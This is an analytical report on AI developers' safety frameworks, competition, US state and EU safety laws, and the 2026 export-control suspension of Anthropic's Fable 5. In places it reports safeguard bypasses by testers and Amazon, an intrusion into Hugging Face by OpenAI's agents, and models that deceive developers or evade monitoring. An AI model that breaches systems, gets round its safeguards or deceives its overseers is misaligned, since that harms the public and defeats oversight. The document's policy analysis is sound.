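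Data retention comes closest to a real test of whether competition forces a developer to choose between its safeguards and its customers. Anthropic announced its alternative to the 30-day rule the month after OpenAI's promise, though banks had already spent months helping to design it. The alternative let Anthropic keep some ability to detect misuse, so competition doesn't always force that choice.

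Google DeepMind also has a framework, but nothing guarantees that any of these companies will keep its safeguards. Amodei called the temptation to save money by dropping classifiers a prisoner's dilemma. That temptation is weaker for companies that can build classifiers as cheap as Anthropic's, but losing customers to false positives is a stronger motive to drop them. A company that keeps its safeguards may also improve its models more slowly than its rivals, as Anthropic's prospectus warns.

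### Escape clauses

Developers can protect themselves by making their safeguards conditional on rivals having them too. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed such a clause when it first set out the idea of safety frameworks. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) warned that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones "move forward as fast as they can".

Under METR's clause, a developer could continue if it believed that other companies' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried every other way to prevent it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause, that its own work was no longer safe, and that the danger was immediate. Using the clause would therefore be a more damaging admission than an ordinary concession.

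Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the proposal, now thinks the wording relied too heavily on tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, and on governments to respond. He expects that a company could invoke its escape clause without alarming anyone if test results were unclear.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a narrow clause for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the much broader second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

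OpenAI's 2025 framework has stricter conditions. OpenAI may relax its requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, but only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, though this requires very little if the other developer has almost none.

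In the repeated game, an escape clause is the threat to stop conceding once a rival withholds. It limits the loss of 5 to the rounds before the developer reacts, and it may deter the rival from withholding at all. But a developer that wants to drop an expensive safeguard also has a reason to assume the worst about a rival's behaviour, and outsiders would find it hard to tell a justified use of the clause from a pretext.

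### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied the company would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. On February 24, 2026, it published version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped that commitment.

Anthropic gave three reasons for changing its policy. Ambiguous test results had left it with a weak case for asking others to act, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the safeguards it had planned for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It preferred to change the policy before its models reached the higher capability levels.

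Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. On this argument, a long pause by one company has a small or even negative b in the game.

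The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For CB-1 it expects to meet both standards. At higher thresholds they are far apart:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Safeguards that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat, probably with security near SL4 |
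| Automated research | Ambitious security projects, AI analysis of records of all critical development work, regular alignment tests | Protection against leading states and the company's own staff, including its chief executive |

The difference between the two columns is roughly the part of the burden that Anthropic won't promise to carry alone. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy started with strong safeguards, which the company could lower if competitors didn't match them. Anthropic now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

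An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that can automate research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, again delaying if necessary. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

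These promises are narrow. The first two don't apply to a model that has crossed only CB-2, and one careless competitor is enough to cancel the second. The third doesn't cover any safeguard that would burden Anthropic much more than the competitor. In April, Anthropic added that it might also pause in other circumstances.

The rewrite did not lower any existing safeguard, and it added reporting duties. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report and acknowledge in it when its models pose significant risks, even if rivals' models make its own contribution relatively small. If it relies heavily on such a comparison to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report. Anthropic must also describe how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

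### A correction or a broken promise

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, first reacted "rather negative[ly]" but came to support the change on balance. They thought Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep its promise and then use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option because they had never thought a pause likely, and because the second would tempt Anthropic to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't.

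Their support came with several objections. They thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They argued that if Anthropic believes only collective action will work, it should be campaigning harder for regulation.

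Other critics objected to how Anthropic had presented the old policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. In one exchange, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger rebuked someone for doubting that the policy made clear when the company would pause. Hubinger later replied that he had only said the lines were clear and had not promised they would never change. Habryka agreed that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but thought people should still hold the company responsible for breaking its word.

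Mowshowitz took a similar view in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He was glad that Anthropic had admitted the change before it had to act on it, but thought the broken promise would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other. He also feared that Anthropic could now use its competitors' behaviour to excuse almost any risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, said he had never believed in the policy.

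The old text let Anthropic change its mind, so the critics' case depends mostly on what employees said about that text. Karnofsky accepts part of this case, writing that people could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The damage matters in a repeated game because a developer will concede only if it expects its rivals to keep conceding too.

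Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic later paused for an extended period at significant cost. Anthropic's delay of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 comes closer to that than anything before it, although six weeks may be too short to count.

### Whether better coordination would help

Karnofsky supports the rewrite, but he denies that the race is a coordination problem. He also denies that it is a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders, which he does not name, would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

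Suppose one rival in the game values each concession at 1 instead of 2. It gets 2 − 3 = −1 if both developers concede, 0 if neither does, and 1 + 4 = 5 if only the other developer concedes. The rival therefore has nothing to gain from an agreement that both will concede, however much it trusts the other developer.

Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by one company would persuade anyone else to act. As long as the evidence of danger is ambiguous, he expects most people would see the pause as crying wolf, and competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He thinks a company is more credible when it calls for a general slowdown while it is winning. He doesn't rule out that pausing alone could someday be right, but he opposed committing to it in advance, partly because he felt the old commitment put pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments.

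OpenAI's behaviour since then is some evidence against the bleakest version of this view. In August 2026, it held back its own research at what it called great cost, so at least one of Anthropic's closest rivals will sometimes slow down too. But OpenAI was responding to an attack by its own agents and to evidence about its own model, and it might have done the same if Anthropic had conceded nothing.

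If Karnofsky is right about even one capable competitor, voluntary promises among the others won't get that competitor to join. A law could require it to adopt the safeguards anyway, but its payoff in the example would still be −1, so it would have a reason to lobby against the law.

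## Legal duties set off by the developer's own finding

Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require the largest developers to write a safety framework and follow it, but mostly let the companies choose the thresholds and safeguards. A safeguard that a developer once promised voluntarily can therefore become a legal duty when the developer concedes that its model has crossed a threshold. Because safeguards can differ between companies, the first to concede could still lose customers, which a law requiring the same safeguards of every developer could prevent.

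### What outsiders can check

Whether these laws apply depends on facts such as training compute and revenue, not on whether a developer finds its model dangerous. The three state laws cover anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

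Outsiders can estimate the computation from the number of chips and how long they ran, and a company's accounts show its revenue. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to review these definitions every year and aim for ones that outsiders can verify. The law doesn't require this for capability thresholds, although they determine which safeguards a developer must apply.

Training computation is a rough guide to a model's danger. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety rules assumed the rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. A capability test measures something closer to the danger, but the developer runs the test and interprets the result. The laws use computation to determine who needs a framework, and much of what the framework requires depends on the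 developer's own finding.

### California

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how the developer tests models against them, and how it applies safeguards based on the results.

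A catastrophic risk is a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Cyberattacks that a person directs with a model's help don't clearly fit this definition, so a developer that neglected safeguards against human hackers might argue that the law doesn't cover such attacks.

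A developer doesn't have to notify the state separately when it finds that a model has crossed a threshold. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and any involvement of outside evaluators. This duty applies whatever the results are. An ordinary system card is enough if it contains the information.

The developer sends summaries of its risk assessments for models it uses internally to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office keeps these summaries confidential. A developer that concedes that an unreleased model has crossed a threshold could therefore wait months to tell the state, and the public might never find out.

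Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Crossing a threshold doesn't count as an incident. An incident requires actual harm, except when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially increases catastrophic risk.

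A developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or report an incident, or makes a false statement about its risks or compliance. Only California's Attorney General can sue. Lawmakers had reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the State Assembly. They had also dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments of internal models. Anthropic supported the bill.

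### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text closely follows California's law but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle thresholds and safeguards (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

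New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer also commits a violation if it breaks its own framework.

The new office can also write rules to implement the law, and may consider requiring developers to report more or to submit their frameworks. Its rules could specify how much detail a framework needs, which would make vague thresholds harder to defend.

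Regardless of how dangerous their models are, large developers must also give the office a statement of their ownership and contact details, renew it at least every two years, and pay a share of the office's costs. A developer that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

Illinois became the third state with such a law when it enacted SB 315 in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as sharing the same core template. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers must file an ownership statement from January 1, 2027, and have a framework from January 1, 2028. The penalties match New York's. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours to both the state's emergency agency and its Attorney General. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit. By contrast, the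 law firm Akerman notes that California and New York have no clear way to verify that a developer follows its framework.

President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard". The California and New York laws could be prime targets, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If all three state laws were struck down, the promises in American frameworks would mostly be voluntary again.

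### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most advanced models. They can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers these models, a company divides each risk into tiers and describes the safeguards each tier would require. It also estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier any of them has reached.

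CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the company decides how much risk is acceptable. But the company must set measurable risk tiers in advance, so it can't simply raise its tolerance when a model is ready for release.

Before putting a model on the EU market, the company identifies and analyses the model's risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The European Commission's code also commits the company to deciding on this basis whether to continue developing, selling or using the model. California only requires a developer to do what it promised in its own framework, which may be less.

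The company must also give the EU's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. The regulator therefore receives the company's risk analysis even if the company found nothing dangerous.

The code also favours caution when a company can't tell whether its model is dangerous. Its introductory principles call for state-of-the-art measures in many cases, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule the risk out. The company would then have to do more work, much as it would after conceding the threshold as a precaution. But how much a company documents should be proportionate to the risk, so a finding of low risk still saves some effort.

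The introduction also states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it does not say the same about a company's finding that its model has reached a dangerous tier.

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. These fines are for breaking the Act, since the code of practice is voluntary and a company can try to show compliance in another way.

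### Which duties depend on the finding

The EU entries in this table apply to companies that have signed the code. The New York and Illinois duties had not taken full effect by December 2026.

| Duty | Where it applies | Does it depend on the developer's finding? |
|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework and keep it up to date | All three states, EU | No |
| Assess a new model and report the results | All three states, EU | No |
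| Summarise assessments of the risks from internal use | All three states | No |
| Report serious incidents | All three states, EU | No |
| File an ownership statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | New York, Illinois | No |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Illinois | No |
| Apply the safeguards that the framework attaches to a threshold or tier | All three states, EU | Yes |
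| Delay or stop work on a model | States, if the framework promises it; EU, as part of deciding whether to proceed | Yes |
| Add safeguards and reassess until the risk is acceptable | EU | Yes |

The duties that apply whatever a developer finds about its model are mostly paperwork, which a company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue can easily afford. The expensive duties, such as running classifiers, protecting the weights and holding back a model, depend on what the developer finds. If it finds that its model is below every threshold, it can satisfy the state laws largely by publishing documents.

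### How a concession creates a legal duty

Suppose a developer's framework promises a certain monitoring system for any model that crosses a cybersecurity threshold. The developer can leave the system out as long as its tests put the model below the threshold. Once it concedes that the model has crossed the threshold, leaving the system out violates the framework. Before SB 53, that would have brought only criticism, but now it also breaks California law.

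A developer can't avoid these duties simply by skipping the tests, because its framework normally promises to run them. But some test results can support a finding either above or below the threshold. SB 53 gives some protection to a developer that wrongly reports that its model is below a threshold, because it doesn't penalise statements about risk that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

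That exemption covers only statements, so it doesn't excuse a developer that concedes a threshold and then fails to provide a promised safeguard, even if the developer honestly misread its own framework. An honest mistake in the finding therefore carries less legal risk than one in the safeguards that follow a concession. The Attorney General may still treat an honest mistake leniently, and the penalty depends on severity.

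Conceding also makes a violation easier to prove. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General. After a concession, the employee only has to show that a promised safeguard is missing. If the developer had found the model below the threshold, the employee would first have to show that the finding was wrong or that the developer had not followed its own testing procedure.

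The law adds little expense for a developer that would have kept its promises anyway, though it makes it harder to drop a safeguard quietly later. The state penalties are small for a developer tempted to break a promise. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, which Anthropic took in roughly every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. If a 28-day delay costs $0.5 billion in sales, as in the earlier worked example, that loss equals 500 maximum penalties.

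These penalties are therefore too small to make a purely profit-minded company provide an expensive safeguard, or to give it much reason to avoid conceding. A lawsuit could cost far more than the penalty if it exposed internal documents or drove away customers. The total penalty could also rise if a court counted one missing safeguard as many violations, since SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations.

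### How the laws can reward vague wording

A developer can also reduce its legal exposure by writing a vague framework before it tests anything. Suppose one company promises to install a specific classifier if a model scores above 80% on a particular test. Another promises "appropriate" safeguards if it judges that a model could significantly help an attacker. Both companies' models then score 85% on that test, and neither company installs the classifier.

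The Attorney General could prove the first company's violation with just the test score and a list of the safeguards in use. To win against the second company, the state would have to show that the company had judged its model dangerous, or should have under its own framework, and that its safeguards were not appropriate. The company that made a clear promise is therefore more likely to pay a penalty, even if both are equally careless.

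Stelling and colleagues had already found this vagueness in most frameworks before SB 53 took effect, but companies now have a legal reason to keep it. A company with a strict framework also has more promises it could break than a competitor with a lax one, so the laws do little to reduce the disadvantage of having promised more.

A developer can also weaken its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but doesn't require the new version to be as strict as the old one. A company that expects its next model to cross a threshold could therefore weaken that threshold's safeguards first. The laws' main deterrent is that the company must explain the change publicly.

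New York's requirement for detail and the EU's for measurable tiers could limit vague wording. Developers would still have to use judgement, because even a precise threshold can require an expert to decide whether a model gives someone "significant" help. Vague wording can also hurt the developer, because critics may read it more strictly than the company intended. OpenAI ran into this problem about a month after SB 53 took effect.

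### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and used classifiers to send high-risk traffic to the weaker GPT-5.2. Fortune reported that OpenAI also held back full API access, which would have let customers automate the model at scale. These safeguards were mainly meant to prevent misuse.

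The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that a High rating also required safeguards against misalignment. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI's framework called for these safeguards in models with High cybersecurity risk. They would guard against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release, and argued that this violated SB 53.

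OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the model's system card to clarify it. Under that reading, the extra safeguards were needed only if a model had High cyber abilities "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and the judgement of experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

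But OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI therefore couldn't prove the model lacked it, especially since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which sponsored SB 53, read the relevant documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law demands so little. A company can adopt whatever safety plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

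On OpenAI's reading, the safeguards are compulsory only if the company makes two findings about its own model, one about cyber abilities and one about autonomy. OpenAI couldn't rule out High cyber abilities, so it treated the model as having them. It couldn't measure autonomy definitively either, but it accepted indirect evidence that the model fell short of the threshold. The framework may have been meant to set different standards of proof for the two abilities, but the less cautious standard, used for autonomy, spared OpenAI the extra safeguards.

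The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No official ruling on the dispute appears to be public. The annual reports that SB 53 requires from January 2027 are unlikely to settle the dispute, because they will contain only anonymised, combined information about incidents and employee complaints.

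After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard, protections against misalignment for models in large-scale internal use. If OpenAI's February reading was correct, the answer would depend partly on how autonomous those models were.

The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law only because OpenAI, out of caution, had conceded that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High threshold for cybersecurity. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had scored almost as well, but OpenAI had found it below High. If OpenAI had found the same for GPT-5.3-Codex, the framework would not have required the disputed safeguards.

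The accusation didn't stop OpenAI from making further concessions, including Astra's Critical rating.

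## How governments, customers and investors react

When a developer concedes that its model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold, outsiders learn that the model is powerful as well as dangerous. A government may restrict the model because of the danger, or may want to use it because it is so capable. A bank may worry about depending on a model that officials could withdraw, but still want it before attackers get something similar. These reactions can add to the cost of conceding or offset part of it.

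The harshest reaction so far came in June 2026, when a US government order took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 off the market three days after their release.

### The export-control order

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9. It considered their underlying model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only vetted partners got Mythos 5, while Fable 5 had classifiers meant to block that ability. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch.

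Testers still got past some of the safeguards. Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute wrote on X that his team got malicious answers to single questions within a few hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). After two more days, the team could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of a malicious task.

Amazon, which owns shares in Anthropic and sells its models, found another bypass. Its researchers used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. SiliconANGLE cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the findings.

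On June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States or employed by Anthropic, from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

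Anthropic complied but objected the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said the letter had not specified the security concern, and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix any flaws. The flaws were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a bypass.

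Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be transparent, set out in law and based on technical facts.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, 18 days after the order, according to Axios' *Trump administration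 lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers regained access the next day.

Anthropic also had to make concessions of another kind to bring Fable 5 back. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and much of Anthropic's revenue comes from coding. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, technical staff to help with testing, and a "significant compute allocation" for government research. It did not say what any of this would cost. Early access could also delay later releases.

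The lost sales were probably small for Anthropic, whose second-quarter revenue was $11.56 billion, or about $127 million a day, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If Anthropic lost 10% of its revenue while Fable 5 was unavailable, as in the earlier worked example, the 18 days cost it about $230 million, not counting any sales lost because customers became wary of its next model.

### Whether the warnings or the bypass caused the order

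The order concerned cybersecurity, for which Anthropic's policy has no threshold, so it did not technically follow from a concession. But Anthropic had been saying since April that the cyber abilities of its Mythos models were too dangerous for general sale, which gave the government much the same information as a concession would have.

Those warnings alone did not lead to an order. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and for the next nine weeks officials worked with the company on AI security policy without restricting the model. Earlier concessions, such as those for Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, don't appear to have led to export controls either. Anthropic and the government agree that the order followed a report of a bypass, so the bypass almost certainly triggered it.

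When Anthropic repeated Amazon's work on other models, several that were less capable than Fable 5 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. The government still singled out Fable 5 and restricted none of the others. If these tests are right, officials were worried less by what the bypass had revealed than by what else Fable 5 might do without its safeguards. They had learned about those abilities largely from Anthropic.

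Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Anthropic for this. He wrote that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

The UK findings may also have given officials a better reason for the order than the one Anthropic rebutted. Davies reported "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic could still correctly say nobody had found one, but a bypass that gets a model to carry out malicious tasks is more serious than one that gets it to fix known flaws. SiliconANGLE could not establish whether the UK work influenced the order.

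David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave yet another explanation, saying that the White House had asked Amodei to fix or withdraw Fable 5 and that Amodei had declined. If so, Anthropic might have avoided the order by acting sooner, since it trained a new classifier in less than three weeks. But Sacks is a hostile source who had publicly attacked Anthropic before.

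The Trump administration was in dispute with Anthropic before the June order. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that each passing day proved the Pentagon had been right, and his department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security.

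Officials most likely issued the order because they believed the model was dangerous, had heard that its safeguards had failed, and already distrusted the company. OpenAI's experience with Astra fits this explanation. OpenAI conceded a Critical cyber threshold in September and began releasing the model two days later, apparently without a similar order. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had warned the White House in August, and by then officials had already dealt with the Fable case.

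The dispute also showed that developers and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have started drafting a scale with four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone else could find it

Amazon's technique would score low on the first if Anthropic's tests are right. A developer that scores bypasses of its own model benefits from low scores, so the scale would depend on independent testing by the government or others.

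### Customers who left and customers who wanted in

The Friday evening shutdown gave customers a new reason to hesitate, because they could suddenly lose a model they relied on. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, said dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, some in the middle of vital research. In France, the politicians Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau called the order a wake-up call and urged Europeans to support local companies such as Mistral AI. A European Commission spokesperson said such measures should not discriminate against partners.

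Even customers who stayed had extra work. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool, autonomous agent and outside service that could send requests to Fable 5. They also had to check whether foreign employees or contractors could reach it indirectly, since letting a foreign national in the United States use a controlled model can count as an export. The firm recommended reviewing these controls for any frontier model, so some of the work also fell on customers of Anthropic's competitors, who might face the same problem next.

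The complaints also show how much people wanted the models. Warnings about a model have not deterred hospitals that protest losing it, and Axios described developers as eagerly awaiting Fable 5's return. The warnings about Mythos probably even attracted customers, since companies that run critical systems want to find flaws before attackers do.

Anthropic's customer numbers suggest that it gained far more business than it lost. On September 30, 2026, 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from more than 1,500 at the end of 2025, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. But this measure is slow to show departures, because a customer that spent $200,000 by June and then left would still have counted in September. Many of the 11,900 may also never have needed a Mythos-class model.

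### The charge that warnings are marketing

Critics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating danger for two purposes. Sacks described its warnings as "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it scares officials into writing rules that suit it. Girnus accused it of turning danger into "a brand", which would mean the warnings are aimed at customers.

One reply is that the abilities are real. Project Glasswing uncovered more than 10,000 candidate vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in major software projects between April and June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*. Some may turn out to be harmless or mistaken, but a company that had invented the danger could not have found many real ones.

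Anthropic's losses are a better reply to the charge that its warnings are publicity. A company that only wanted publicity could have warned about Fable 5 without blocking nearly all biology questions, overriding its customers' data contracts or doubling its safeguards staff. The order then showed that a company can lose its newest product for weeks because it warned of danger. Anthropic may not have foreseen that in April, but it has kept issuing warnings since.

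The share prospectus that Anthropic filed on October 26 supports both sides. Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the danger "quite a lot", along with Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that the company sounds as normal as possible. If talk of danger helped to raise money, Anthropic would have had good reason to include more of it. A cynic could answer that Anthropic tells each audience what will make it buy, so it tells software customers that its models are dangerous but reassures investors.

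The charge that these concessions are advertising is more convincing for cybersecurity than for biology. A bank that hears a model is dangerously good at hacking learns that the model could find flaws in the bank's own systems. A drug company that hears a model has crossed a biological threshold learns mainly that the model may refuse its questions. A warning can be honest and still increase sales, and those sales offset some of the developer's losses from conceding, whatever its motive. But people who regard one concession as advertising are less likely to take the next one seriously.

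### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed confidentially for a share offering days before the June order. Kahn thought the order could make investors less enthusiastic, and SiliconANGLE wrote that it would almost certainly change the timetable. Anthropic still went public in November, within the period people had expected before the order.

Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO prospectus, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic tells investors that it regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. It says it cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will correctly identify which abilities to restrict, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports. It adds that failing to manage these risks could hurt its brand and its results. It may also be unable to insure itself, because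 the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

Anthropic warns investors that its positions and its executives' statements have already drawn criticism from influential politicians and regulators. The possible consequences it lists are investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government purchasing and visa decisions affecting its employees, according to Politico, as cited in Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. That passage does not name Trump. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that the risk factors also include the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation.

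Anthropic presents these as consequences of speaking out on safety and regulation in general. A concession is one way of speaking out, but a developer that never conceded a threshold could still anger officials by campaigning for stricter laws. Companies also list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common. The list shows what Anthropic's lawyers consider possible, but not how likely it is.

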